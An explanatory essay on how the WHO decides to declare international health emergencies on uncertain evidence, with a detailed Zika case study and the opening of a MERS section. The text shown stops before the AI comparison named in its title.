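# Declaring international emergencies on uncertain evidence: Zika, MERS, Ebola in Congo and the case of AI

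## What does declaring an international health emergency involve?

In February 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared an international health emergency over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that doctors suspected of causing birth defects but had not shown to do so. The WHO has never declared an emergency over MERS, a severe respiratory disease that people catch from camels and from each other, although an expert committee met ten times to consider doing so. It declared one in July 2019 over the Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2018, after the committee had advised against it three times.

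The International Health Regulations (IHR) governed the decisions on Zika, MERS and Ebola. This treaty requires nearly every state to report serious health events to WHO, and gives WHO's head, the Director-General, the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). The power is fairly new. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, recounts that the 1969 Regulations covered only a short list of named diseases and offered no good way to respond to SARS, the new coronavirus that crossed borders in 2003. Member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005. The new text, in force since 2007, covers any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its cause.

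### The definition

Article 1 of the Regulations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reprints, packs three conditions into one sentence:

- The event is "extraordinary".
- It is "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease".
- It has the potential to need a coordinated international response (the treaty's words are "to potentially require").

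The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", so whoever makes the decision has to argue each time that the event qualifies. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the grounds for the most recent declaration, made in May 2026 over an Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda. Some were findings: eight of the first thirteen samples tested positive, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. But the Director-General's reasons for calling the event extraordinary also included "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease and how far it had spread.

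The treaty defines a public health risk loosely, as "a likelihood of an event that may affect adversely the health of human populations". It doesn't specify how high the likelihood must be. The disease doesn't need to have crossed a border yet, since a risk of spread is enough. The related definitions are also broad. An "event" includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and a "disease" is a condition that presents or could present significant harm.

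The condition about a coordinated response similarly requires only that one is "potentially" needed. A Director-General who thinks countries may turn out to need a joint response can declare an emergency without showing that they need one now.

So the text allows a declaration on suspicion but does not require one, and other parts of the Regulations weigh against it. Their purpose, under Article 2, is a response that is proportionate to the risk and avoids unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Read literally, the definition would cover many outbreaks that nobody has proposed to call emergencies. Because the treaty specifies no probability, two experts with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the text.

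### Article 12, step by step

Most events reach WHO through a government. When a state detects a worrying event, it assesses it using a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which has four questions: is the impact on public health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough to require notification. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them. According to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023), WHO then does its own verification and risk assessment before considering whether to convene a committee.

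The Regulations also cover a state that knows too little to complete the flow chart. The old wording was that such a state "may" keep WHO informed. The 2024 amendment changed "may" to "should", according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which prints both versions side by side.

Article 12 then governs the decision itself. The Director-General must consider five things:

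- information from the affected state or states;
- the Annex 2 flow chart;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles, the available scientific evidence "and other relevant information";
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

The article does not rank these by importance, and the phrase "other relevant information" means the Director-General may consider more than what scientists have established.

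A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the affected state about that preliminary view. If the two disagree and cannot settle the matter within 48 hours, the question of whether there is an emergency goes through the committee procedure in Article 49. If they agree, paragraph 2 of Article 12 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views "on appropriate temporary recommendations", the advice to states that goes with a declaration. The paragraph does not mention asking the committee whether there is an emergency.

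This is easy to miss because for seventeen years Directors-General always put both questions to the committee before declaring an emergency. The more natural reading of the text is that the Director-General must weigh the committee's advice if he has it, but doesn't have to wait for it if the state agrees. One could argue that a declaration must wait, because the committee's advice is still on the list of five things to consider. WHO adopted the first reading in May 2026, when the Director-General declared an emergency before any committee had met. In his statement, he listed the information from the two governments, the scientific evidence and the risk assessment as things he had considered, and did not mention committee advice.

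The Director-General picks the Emergency Committee's members separately for each event from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. According to PAHO, the committee advises on whether the event is an emergency, whether an existing emergency should end, and what the temporary recommendations should contain. The affected state may present its case to the members but may not ask them to postpone the meeting. The committee deliberates in private and publishes a short summary afterwards, so outsiders see only part of the reasoning.

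The Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency, and neither the committee nor the affected state can veto the decision. Directors-General have nearly always followed the committee's advice. The one clear exception came in July 2022, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox (a viral disease related to smallpox) although the committee's members had failed to agree on one.

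Under Article 15 of the Regulations, temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time, so the committee has to keep meeting to review the emergency. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that in the 2026 Ebola emergency the committee met for the third time on 17 November, and the Director-General decided the next day that the emergency continued. The Regulations also do not allow the recommendations to continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, though Directors-General have kept renewing those for polio for more than a decade.

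To end an emergency, the Director-General consults the affected states again, considers the committee's advice and decides that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state can also propose ending it. Formal advice may continue afterwards. ASIL Insights (2024), a publication of the American Society of International Law, describes how WHO followed the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies with longer-lasting "standing recommendations".

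### What changes in law

Declaring an international health emergency changes less than the name suggests. A week after the Zika declaration, *Zika virus as a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Villarreal, 2016) pointed out that the declaration had added no legal obligations for states. States must report unusual events, maintain surveillance and avoid excessive restrictions on travel and trade whether or not an emergency has been declared.

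The temporary recommendations are not binding. Under Article 43, a state may go further than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect its people equally well. If the measure seriously disrupts the movement of travellers or goods, the state must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO may then ask the state to reconsider but cannot compel it to. In May 2026, WHO advised all countries against closing their borders over Ebola. Völkerrechtsblog reports that within days the United States had barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan.

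A declaration places duties on WHO. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations allow only after a declaration. WHO may also share with all states information that the affected government gave it in confidence. Under amendments in force since September 2025, WHO must also work to get vaccines, tests and treatments to the countries that need them, and states undertake to help on request, "subject to applicable law and available resources". Villarreal's point now needs a small correction, though that qualification makes the new duty on states weak.

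The indirect effects are probably larger. Although the Regulations attach no fund to a declaration, Villarreal compared it to a spotlight that draws money and attention to a problem. Völkerrechtsblog cites research that found that governments invoked the COVID-19 declaration in emergency decrees and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

### A second level since 2025

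Until September 2025 the Director-General could only declare an emergency or not declare one. Without a declaration there were no formal recommendations, even if the threat was worrying and poorly understood. WHO does grade emergencies internally, to decide how much of its own staff and money to commit, but a grade is not an alert to states under the treaty.

The amendments of 2024 created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international health emergency that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

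- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

All four must hold. The Director-General takes up the question only after finding that there is an ordinary international health emergency. He did so for the first time in May 2026 and answered no. WHO (2026) rated the risk from the Ebola outbreak as high in the affected countries and their region but low worldwide.

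The new pandemic emergency level adds little legal force. Recommendations remain non-binding, and the Regulations mostly apply the same provisions to a pandemic emergency as to an ordinary one. The new level does provide a way to signal that an event threatens most of the world at once, but its reach is incomplete because eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the amendments, several of them only until their parliaments could approve the text. The level also sits above an ordinary emergency. Member states turned down a proposal for an "early action alert" below one, so for a threat that may turn out to be nothing, the choice is still whether or not to declare an emergency.

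### The record since 2009

The table gives every declaration, followed by the events for which a committee met and WHO never declared.

| Event | Declared | Committee meetings that ended without a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | none |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | none |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | none |
| Zika and clusters of microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | none |
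| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | October 2018, April 2019, June 2019 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 22–23 January 2020 (members divided) |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | June 2022 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | none |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | none |
| MERS | never | ten, July 2013 to September 2015 |
| Yellow fever, Angola and DRC | never | May and August 2016 |
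| Ebola, Équateur province, DRC | never | May 2018 |

Microcephaly, in the Zika row, is a birth defect in which a baby's head, and usually the brain, is abnormally small.

For six of these twelve events, at least one meeting ended without a declaration. Three of those six were later declared emergencies, COVID-19 after a week, so a decision not to declare is provisional.

### False alarms and missed alarms

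WHO can make two kinds of error when it decides whether to declare an emergency on uncertain evidence. In a false alarm, it declares an emergency over a threat that would not have caused the feared harm even without the declaration. In a missed alarm, it declares an emergency late, or not at all, over a threat that does cause serious harm. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the usual example of a late declaration. The first reports came from Guinea in March 2014, WHO declared an emergency in August, and more than 11,000 people had died by the time the epidemic ended.

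A household smoke detector can make both errors. If it goes off over burnt toast that would never have set the house on fire, that is a false alarm. If it stays silent during a real fire, or goes off only once the stairs are burning, that is a missed alarm. A correct alarm can also look false afterwards. If the detector wakes the family in time to take a smouldering pan off the stove, the house does not burn, and a neighbour who sees the kitchen the next morning may well think it was a false alarm.

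## Why was Zika declared an emergency before its link to birth defects was proven?

Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared the Zika emergency on 1 February 2016. By then doctors in Brazil had been seeing an unusual number of babies with microcephaly for about five months, and many of the doctors suspected Zika. But some of the rise in reported cases might have come from doctors looking harder for them, and even if all of it was real, something other than the virus might have caused it.

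### What doctors knew on 1 February 2016

Zika had a reputation as a mild virus. Scientists first isolated it in 1947, from a monkey in Uganda. The first documented outbreak, on the Pacific island of Yap in 2007, infected about three-quarters of the population with no reported deaths, according to *Interplay between flaviviruses and the interferon response*, a review of Zika and related viruses. Around 80% of people who catch Zika have no symptoms. The rest usually get a fever, a rash or red eyes.

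In early 2015 an illness with a rash spread through north-eastern Brazil, and laboratories identified Zika in the country that May. Microcephaly cases began to rise in August, according to *Association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil* (de Araújo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2016), and the health ministry declared a national emergency in November. Doctors in ordinary practice noticed the rise and were the first to suspect Zika, according to *Still on the Brazilian Response to the Microcephaly Epidemic* (Ximenes, Miranda-Filho and colleagues, 2023). The timing fitted their suspicion, because damage in early pregnancy becomes visible at birth about six to eight months later, so a virus that spread in the first half of the year would lead to affected births in the second half.

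Researchers had also found genetic material from the virus in the amniotic fluid of two women in the north-eastern state of Paraíba whose fetuses had microcephaly. *Zika Virus*, a 2016 review of the prospects for vaccines and drugs, quotes a risk assessment of 24 November 2015 in which the assessors considered a causal link "plausible". The two cases showed that the virus could reach a fetus but not that it had damaged the brain, because when a large share of a region's people catch a virus, some babies with any given birth defect will have been exposed to it anyway.

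The case count was hard to interpret. *Does Zika Virus Cause Microcephaly*, an early assessment of the evidence, gives about 6,158 suspected cases in Brazil, of which investigators had confirmed 745. De Araújo and colleagues report that suspected cases had risen to 8,165 by 25 June 2016. Investigators had confirmed 1,638 of them, ruled out 3,466 and were still working on 3,061, so they had ruled out about two in three of the cases they had settled.

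Much of the difficulty in counting cases came from the definition of microcephaly. The Emergency Committee learned at its first meeting that no standard definition existed for surveillance. Doctors diagnose the condition by measuring a baby's head and comparing it with the normal size for the baby's age and sex. A common cut-off is two standard deviations below the average, and the cut-off for severe cases is three. If head sizes follow a bell curve, about 230 in every 10,000 healthy babies fall below the first cut-off and about 13 below the second. Doctors normally record far fewer cases, presumably because nobody investigates a healthy baby with a small head. Once a health ministry asks every hospital to measure and report, the count rises even if microcephaly has not become more common.

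Nobody could be sure of the normal rate of microcephaly either. A clinical review, also titled *Zika Virus*, puts the rate in Brazil in 2015 at 20 per 10,000 live births, 20 times the historical figure, which implies a historical rate of about 1 per 10,000. *Zika Virus and Birth Defects* (Rasmussen, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a rate of about 6 per 10,000 for the United States. Brazilian doctors had probably been missing cases for years. If Brazil's true normal rate was close to the American one, the rise was a little over threefold rather than twentyfold, which would still be alarming.

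A second signal came from French Polynesia, which had a large Zika outbreak in 2013–14. When officials there reviewed their records, they found more neurological disorders than usual from the same period, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can temporarily paralyse the patient. The committee's members found these data "robust and convincing". But Rasmussen and colleagues point out that nobody had reported harm to pregnancies during the earlier Pacific outbreaks, and that nobody had definitively shown that any virus in Zika's family causes birth defects in people.

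The link was hard to prove partly because there was no good diagnostic test for Zika. Most women who had caught Zika had never felt ill, and antibody tests could confuse it with dengue, a related virus common in Brazil. So a woman whose baby was born with microcephaly in November 2015 usually could not find out whether she had caught Zika in March. Santa Rita, Barra and colleagues (2017), in *Association between suspected Zika virus disease during pregnancy and giving birth*, recall that Zika tests were not available when they planned their study in Brazil, and that rumours about other causes were going round.

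### What exactly was the emergency?

The committee met by teleconference for less than four hours. WHO's *Zika Virus IHR Emergency Committee* lists an obstetrician, a bioethicist, an aviation doctor and specialists in mosquito-borne disease among the members, with the epidemiologist David Heymann as chair. Officials from Brazil, France, the United States and El Salvador presented what they had seen. The members then agreed unanimously in an initial poll.

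Chan's statement, WHO's *Zika* (2016), says experts considered a causal link "strongly suspected, though not yet scientifically proven". She declared the emergency over "the recent cluster of microcephaly cases and other neurological disorders reported in Brazil", not over the virus itself. Heymann told reporters the same day that Zika without the suspected complications probably would not have qualified as an emergency, according to *WHO issues Zika health emergency over complications*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

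This choice partly protected the declaration from being discredited. If researchers had later found that a contaminated batch of some chemical, not the virus, was to blame, the cluster of birth defects would still have been real. But an international health emergency has to involve a risk that disease will spread between countries, and birth defects from a local chemical would not spread. Chan could avoid asserting that Zika was the cause, but the argument that other countries were in danger still depended on the suspicion that it was, and on the fact that mosquitoes able to carry the virus live across much of the world.

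### The argument from ignorance

The committee's members published their reasoning soon afterwards. They wrote that they had based their advice on what was not known about the clusters, rather than on what was known about Zika, which they considered a fairly mild disease. People had been asking them how this decision fitted with the Ebola emergency of 2014. They explained that WHO had declared the Ebola emergency because of what scientists had learned about that virus over many years of outbreaks, and had declared this one because scientists did not know what was causing the clusters or how they might relate to Zika.

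Ignorance of the cause can't be sufficient grounds for an emergency, because doctors are always ignorant of the cause of something, and WHO can't declare an emergency over every unexplained illness. The decision also rested on several other considerations, most of which the committee members mention. The clusters had appeared where and when one would expect if Zika were the cause, and nobody had another explanation. The harm, if real, was severe and permanent. The virus was already spreading through a population that had no immunity to it. Research could also resolve the uncertainty. The members expected surveillance data within months, though they thought that finding the cause would take much longer.

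The members also thought the precautions would be worthwhile even if Zika turned out not to cause birth defects. The mosquito that carries Zika, *Aedes aegypti*, also carries dengue and chikungunya (another virus that causes fever and joint pain), so measures against it would still prevent illness. The argument for acting before proof would be much weaker for a threat whose precautions had no other use.

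WHO (2016) published the recommendations with the declaration. They asked governments and researchers to:

- standardise and improve surveillance for microcephaly and Guillain-Barré syndrome, above all where Zika was spreading or might spread;
- intensify research into whether Zika, some other factor or a combination had caused the clusters;
- share clinical, virological and epidemiological data with WHO quickly;
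- develop better diagnostic tests, and work on vaccines and treatments in the longer term;
- control mosquitoes, and give pregnant women and women who might become pregnant the information they needed to protect themselves;
- follow pregnant women who had been exposed until they gave birth.

WHO advised against any restriction on travel or trade. To investigate the causes, the committee's members had in mind post-mortem examinations, studies comparing affected babies with healthy ones, and animal experiments.

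### French Polynesia: measuring the risk

The link between Zika and birth defects was easier to study in French Polynesia, where the outbreak had ended, than in Brazil, where it was still going on. Some affected babies in Brazil had not yet been born, and nobody knew how many women had caught the virus. Researchers could estimate the numbers of affected babies and infected women in French Polynesia. Cauchemez, Besnard and colleagues published their analysis, *Association between Zika virus and microcephaly in French Polynesia, 2013–15* (2016), six weeks after the declaration.

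The researchers began by searching the medical records of the territory's only specialist centre for prenatal diagnosis, and the discharge records of its neonatal wards, for every fetus or baby with microcephaly between September 2013 and July 2015. Specialists reviewed each suspected case. There were eight, five of which ended in a medical termination and three in a birth.

Next they worked out when women had probably caught Zika. Blood samples showed that about 0.8% of people had antibodies to it before the outbreak and 66% afterwards, and weekly reports from general practitioners showed when the infections occurred. The team used these data to estimate how likely a woman who became pregnant in a given week was to catch Zika in each trimester. They then tested which assumption best predicted the dates of the eight cases: that Zika was harmful in one or more trimesters, or that it had no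 effect.

Seven of the eight microcephaly cases occurred between 1 March and 10 July 2014, around the end of the outbreak. The assumption that Zika was harmful in the first trimester fitted the data best, and far better than assuming no effect (p = 0.0007). Under that assumption, microcephaly normally affected 2 in 10,000 babies, and infection in the first trimester added 95 cases per 10,000 infected women (95% confidence interval 34 to 191), or about 1%.

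A rough calculation shows how seven or eight cases lead to a figure of 1%. French Polynesia has about 80 births a week, so about 1,050 women are in the first 13 weeks of pregnancy at any time. If 66% of the population catches Zika over the outbreak, about 690 women catch it during those weeks, and 1% of 690 is about seven.

The same calculation helps explain why nobody had noticed a link to birth defects on Yap. An island with 300 births a year has about 75 women in the first trimester at any moment. If three-quarters of them catch a virus that harms 1% of first-trimester pregnancies, the expected number of cases is about half of one. The lack of reported cases on small islands was therefore very weak evidence that Zika was safe.

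The study was weakened by its small size, with only eight cases. It estimated that infection multiplied the risk by 53, but the data were compatible with anything from 6.5 to more than 1,000. Cauchemez and colleagues could not rule out harm from infection later in pregnancy, and they warned against assuming the same risk in other populations. Still, when they varied their assumptions about the number of births and infections, the estimated first-trimester risk stayed between 76 and 127 per 10,000.

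A 1% risk is much lower than that of rubella, which harms at least 38% of fetuses whose mothers catch it in the first trimester. But Zika can infect two-thirds of a population within months, whereas France sees fewer than ten cases of rubella in pregnant women a year.

### When does suspicion become proof?

Health agencies wanted to know whether they could tell the public plainly that Zika causes birth defects. Two standards of proof were under discussion. Koch's postulates, from the late 19th century, require laboratory demonstrations, and the committee's members had discussed the possibility of eventually meeting them. *Convicting Zika*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, notes that WHO meant to use some version of a framework proposed by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill in 1965 for its final judgement. The framework has nine considerations, such as whether the association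 is strong and whether the exposure came before the illness. Some scientists consider it less rigorous than Koch's postulates.

Rasmussen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added a third standard, designed for birth defects. Thomas Shepard, a pioneer in studying the causes of birth defects, proposed its seven criteria in 1994. Rasmussen and colleagues published the following judgement on 13 April 2016.

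| Shepard's criterion | The evidence on Zika | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure at a critical time in pregnancy | Infections mostly in the first trimester or early in the second | Yes |
| 2. At least two high-quality epidemiological studies that agree | Two studies, both small and without control for other factors | Partially |
| 3. A carefully described, ideally specific, defect | An unusual pattern of severe brain damage, often with excess scalp skin | Yes |
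| 4. A rare exposure followed by a rare defect | Affected pregnancies among women who had travelled briefly to areas with Zika | Yes |
| 5. The same harm in laboratory animals (helpful, not essential) | No published results | No |
| 6. Biological sense | Virus in the brains of affected fetuses; it kills the cells that develop into brain tissue | Yes |
| 7. Proof that the agent acts in an unaltered state | Relevant only to drugs and chemicals | Not applicable |

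Shepard allowed two methods of proof. The first requires criteria 1, 2 and 3 and relies on large population studies. The second requires criteria 1, 3 and 4 and relies on a doctor noticing a rare defect after a rare exposure, because two rare things seldom coincide by chance. Rasmussen and colleagues used the second method because the population studies weren't yet good enough.

Zika was common in Brazil in 2015, so an infection during pregnancy could coincide with a birth defect by chance. Researchers therefore looked at travellers. One woman had spent seven days in Mexico, Guatemala and Belize in the 11th week of her pregnancy. Her blood tested positive for Zika four weeks later, and scans at 19 to 20 weeks showed severe damage to the fetus's brain. After the pregnancy ended, researchers grew live virus from the brain tissue.

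Evidence from travellers is skewed because doctors write up the pregnancies that go wrong and not the thousands that go well. A handful of striking cases among many travellers could be coincidence. The evidence linking Zika to birth defects is stronger because the damage was distinctive. In many of the babies, the skull had partly collapsed after the brain stopped growing, while the scalp kept growing and lay in folds. A 2001 literature search had found only 20 recorded cases of this pattern.

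Besides the French Polynesian study, the other population study was in Rio de Janeiro, where doctors tested 88 pregnant women who had recently developed a rash. Of the 72 who had Zika, 42 had an ultrasound scan, and 12 of those scans (29%) showed something abnormal in the fetus. All 16 women without Zika had normal scans. The 29% from Rio and the 1% from French Polynesia measure different things. The Rio doctors counted every kind of abnormality, after infection at any stage of pregnancy, in women who were all ill enough to have a rash, and they had not yet been able to confirm some of the findings at birth.

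Rasmussen and colleagues judged that the evidence satisfied seven of Bradford Hill's nine considerations. The other two were experimental evidence, since there was still no animal experiment, and a relation between dose and harm, which they thought did not apply to an infection. A month earlier, another team had gone through the same list and concluded that more information was needed. Several of the most important findings, including the French Polynesian study, came out between the two reviews. The conclusion that Zika causes microcephaly came ten weeks after the declaration, much sooner than those who declared the emergency had expected.

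### Recife: comparing affected babies with healthy ones

Shepard's second criterion was still unmet, because nobody had compared babies with microcephaly with a proper control group. De Araújo and colleagues did so at eight public hospitals in Recife, the north-eastern city at the centre of the epidemic. They enrolled 32 babies born with microcephaly between January and May 2016. They matched nearly every one with two babies without it, from the same area and with a similar expected date of birth, for a total of 62 controls.

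Tests of the babies' blood, and of spinal fluid from those with microcephaly, confirmed Zika in 13 of the 32 affected babies and in none of the 62 controls. The team compared the groups using an odds ratio, which is 1 when infection is equally common in both. The usual formula divides by zero when no controls are infected, so the team used a method for sparse data. The resulting estimate was 55.5, with a lower confidence limit of 8.6 and no upper limit.

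Two of the study's findings help in interpreting Brazil's case counts. First, antibodies showed that 80% of the affected babies' mothers had caught Zika at some time, but so had 64% of the control mothers. Most women in Recife who caught it evidently had babies without microcephaly, which is expected if the risk is low and depends on timing. Second, of the 27 affected babies who had brain scans, 16 had normal results. Zika was detected in only 4 of these 16, compared with 7 of the 11 with visible brain damage. So even in a careful study, a definition based on head size probably included some babies whose heads were small for other reasons. The tests may also have missed some infections.

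The team had planned to study 200 cases but published early because the association was so large. The study's funders, including Brazil's health ministry and WHO's regional office for the Americas, helped interpret the data and write the paper. Both organizations had an interest in the answer, but it is hard to see how their involvement could have produced 13 against 0. The final report, *Association between microcephaly, Zika virus infection and other risk factors in Brazil* (de Araújo, Ximenes and colleagues, 2017), covered 91 cases and 173 controls. According to CIDRAP's *Study bolsters Zika-microcephaly link, rules out others*, it was the first study to rule out an association between microcephaly and either vaccines or an important insecticide.

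### From "strongly suspected" to the end of the emergency

The committee met four more times in 2016, and its statements changed as the research developed. WHO (2016) reports that on 8 March the members saw "increasing evidence" of a causal relationship. They also noticed that data from different countries did not agree, and asked for studies in places where Zika had occurred without a cluster of birth defects. In February WHO had only wanted travellers to know the risks, but in March it recommended that pregnant women stay away from areas with outbreaks.

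On 14 June the committee accepted the scientific consensus that Zika is a cause of microcephaly and Guillain-Barré syndrome. WHO (2016) therefore redefined the emergency as "Zika virus infection and its associated congenital and other neurological disorders", which now included the virus itself.

At the same meeting, the members considered whether the Olympic Games, due to open in Rio de Janeiro in August, would spread the virus around the world. They thought the risk was very low, partly because mosquito-borne viruses spread little in the Brazilian winter, and again advised against general travel restrictions. When they met on 1 September, no confirmed Zika cases had been reported among people who had attended the Games. This was encouraging, but it was still early, and most infections cause no symptoms.

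In September the members kept the emergency going because of continuing geographic expansion and "considerable gaps in understanding", according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). They also recommended that WHO start planning for the long term. Eleven weeks later, on 18 November, they advised ending the emergency, and Chan ended it that day. According to WHO's *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), the clusters had needed urgent, coordinated research, but that research had now demonstrated the link, and the lasting problem that remained needed a permanent programme.

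### Was the alarm true?

The committee correctly suspected that Zika was damaging fetuses, and within months the evidence was strong enough to convince most experts. The rise in microcephaly was also real, although early counts exaggerated it.

The harm was less widespread than feared. De Araújo and colleagues (2016) recommended preparing "for a global epidemic of microcephaly", but no such epidemic came. The fullest study of Brazil, *The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017* (Brady, Osgood-Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), drew on more than 4 million births. Medical Xpress' *Study confirms and quantifies Zika-microcephaly link in Brazil* (2019) reports the study's estimate that 92% of Brazil's 8.5 million Zika infections were in the north-east, and that as many as 0.2% of pregnancies resulted in a baby with microcephaly.

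If those numbers are right, the rest of Brazil escaped mainly because few people there caught the virus. The French Polynesian figures support this explanation. An outbreak that infects two-thirds of a population, with a first-trimester risk of 1%, should produce about 16 extra cases of microcephaly for every 10,000 births in a year, which is close to the 0.2% figure (20 per 10,000). So a severe epidemic could account for most or all of what happened in the north-east without any extra local cause. However, surveillance of Zika in Brazil began only in December 2015, after the infections that led to the first wave of birth defects, so the number of those infections is an estimate. The researchers said that only antibody surveys across the country could explain why the north-east suffered so much more.

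Colombia recorded 19,935 suspected Zika infections in pregnant women between September 2015 and April 2017, and associated 157 of them with microcephaly, according to *Interplay between flaviviruses and the interferon response*. That is 0.8%, close to the French Polynesian estimate, although the two are not strictly comparable. Doctors mostly notice infections with symptoms, so the actual number of infections was probably much larger and the risk per infection lower. Even so, the Colombian figures suggest that the virus did the same kind of damage outside Brazil, though on a smaller scale, since Colombia's 157 cases are about a tenth of the number Brazil had confirmed by mid-2016.

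Counts of births may also understate the damage in some places. Five of the eight cases in French Polynesia ended in termination, so birth records alone would have missed them. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin observed that most mothers in Latin America, unlike those in Martinique or Guadeloupe, would not have that option. Comparing birth counts between countries with different abortion laws therefore exaggerates the difference in the virus's effects. Women elsewhere may also have had more warning and avoided mosquitoes or postponed pregnancy, in which case the alarm prevented some of the expected harm. None of these studies can separate that effect from luck.

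### The case against declaring, and against ending

The most obvious objection to the declaration is that the evidence was too poor. Counts of microcephaly cases were unreliable, the definition of the condition was loose, and nobody had done a controlled study. On the day of the declaration, a reporter asked whether WHO was worried about raising a false alarm. Heymann answered that the main concern was to get to the bottom of the possible connection, and that this was "definitely the best measure to take, based on what we know". *Le Quotidien du Médecin* thought Brazil's own early alert was hasty, because the definition of microcephaly was vague, but well founded.

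The declaration is better defended as an attempt to fix the poor evidence than by the fact that the suspicion turned out right, since a reckless guess can also turn out right. Its main recommendations were for a standard definition, better tests and controlled studies, all of which the critics found missing. Some of this work would have happened anyway. CIDRAP reported on the day of the declaration that as many as five studies were already under way, and the Recife team had enrolled its first babies in January. It is therefore uncertain how much the declaration sped up the science.

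A more serious worry is the harm that a mistaken warning could have done to women. Authorities in some of the worst-affected countries advised women to delay pregnancy, and El Salvador asked them in January 2016 to wait until 2018. If the suspicion had been wrong, women would have put off having children needlessly, and some might have ended healthy pregnancies. WHO can fairly reply that El Salvador acted before the declaration, and that in February WHO itself recommended giving women the information to decide for themselves, without telling anyone to delay. But this only partly answers the worry, because declaring a global emergency makes every warning about the same threat more persuasive, including those WHO did not issue.

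The decision to end the emergency can be criticised as premature. The virus had not gone away, there was no vaccine, and the committee accepted in November that many aspects of the disease "remain to be understood". Such gaps had been a reason to continue the emergency in September. Officials replied that an emergency is a tool for urgent coordination and is poorly suited to a permanent problem. Heymann said that Zika still needed a "robust technical response", according to the medical news site Healio (2016). WHO moved the work into its regular programmes, where it was to receive high-level attention and more sustained funding, according to CIDRAP's *WHO scales back Zika public health emergency*.

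The emergency arguably ended late. The committee had justified it on the grounds that the cause of the birth defects was unknown, and by mid-June the cause was known. The members then kept the emergency in force for five more months on different grounds: the virus was spreading and gaps in knowledge remained. Both were still true in November. The clearest change since September was that WHO now had a transition plan, which the members reviewed and approved at their last meeting.

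## Why did the committee on MERS advise against a declaration ten times?

Scientists first identified the coronavirus that causes MERS, or Middle East respiratory syndrome, in 2012. It kills about a third of people with laboratory-confirmed infections and spreads from person to person mainly in hospitals. In May 2013 Margaret Chan called MERS "a threat to the entire world", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Assessing the Threat of MERS*. She convened an Emergency Committee that July.

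The committee advised against a declaration at nine of its ten meetings; the first ended without a verdict. WHO's summary page, *MERS-CoV IHR Emergency Committee*, mistakenly dates the last meeting to July 2015. The meeting's own statement, reprinted in full in *WHO Statement On The 10th Meeting Of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2015), gives the date as 2 September 2015, as does the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, in *IHR Emergency Committee alerts to continued and significant public health risks*.

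### What nobody knew about the virus

When the committee first met, doctors did not know how people outside hospitals were catching MERS, and they came to suspect camels only gradually. At its fourth meeting, in December 2013, the committee cited new information about the virus in camels as one reason for continued concern, according to KFF's *WHO Emergency Committee On MERS Says Situation Not An Emergency*. In June 2014 David Heymann, who later chaired the Zika committee, spoke of a "high suspicion" that camels were involved. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO statement on the Sixth Meeting*, he called for studies comparing infected people with healthy ones to find out how people were catching the virus.

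Nobody knew how many mild cases there were either. Laboratories mostly test people who are already ill, so a person who carried the virus without symptoms would usually go uncounted. If there were many such people, MERS was less deadly than it looked, but it was also spreading more than the recorded cases showed. These carriers might also have infected the patients who had not been in contact with a camel or a known case. The source of those infections was still unknown in September 2015, according to ECDC.

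The most important unknown was whether the virus could keep spreading between people without new infections from camels. This depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, each generation of cases tends to be smaller than the last and the chain dies out. One introduced case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. In May 2015 Korean officials put R for MERS at 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 5 for SARS and 12 for measles, according to Choi's *Analysis of Disaster Response Across Crisis Stages*. An R of 0.65 gives about three cases, and an R of 0.9 would give ten. At 1 or above the formula no longer applies, because a chain can continue indefinitely.

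### The first refusals

The committee first met on 9 July 2013, for three hours. Members decided that "additional information was needed in a number of areas", according to *WHO Statement On Today's MERS-CoV Meeting* (2013), and agreed to meet again the following week.

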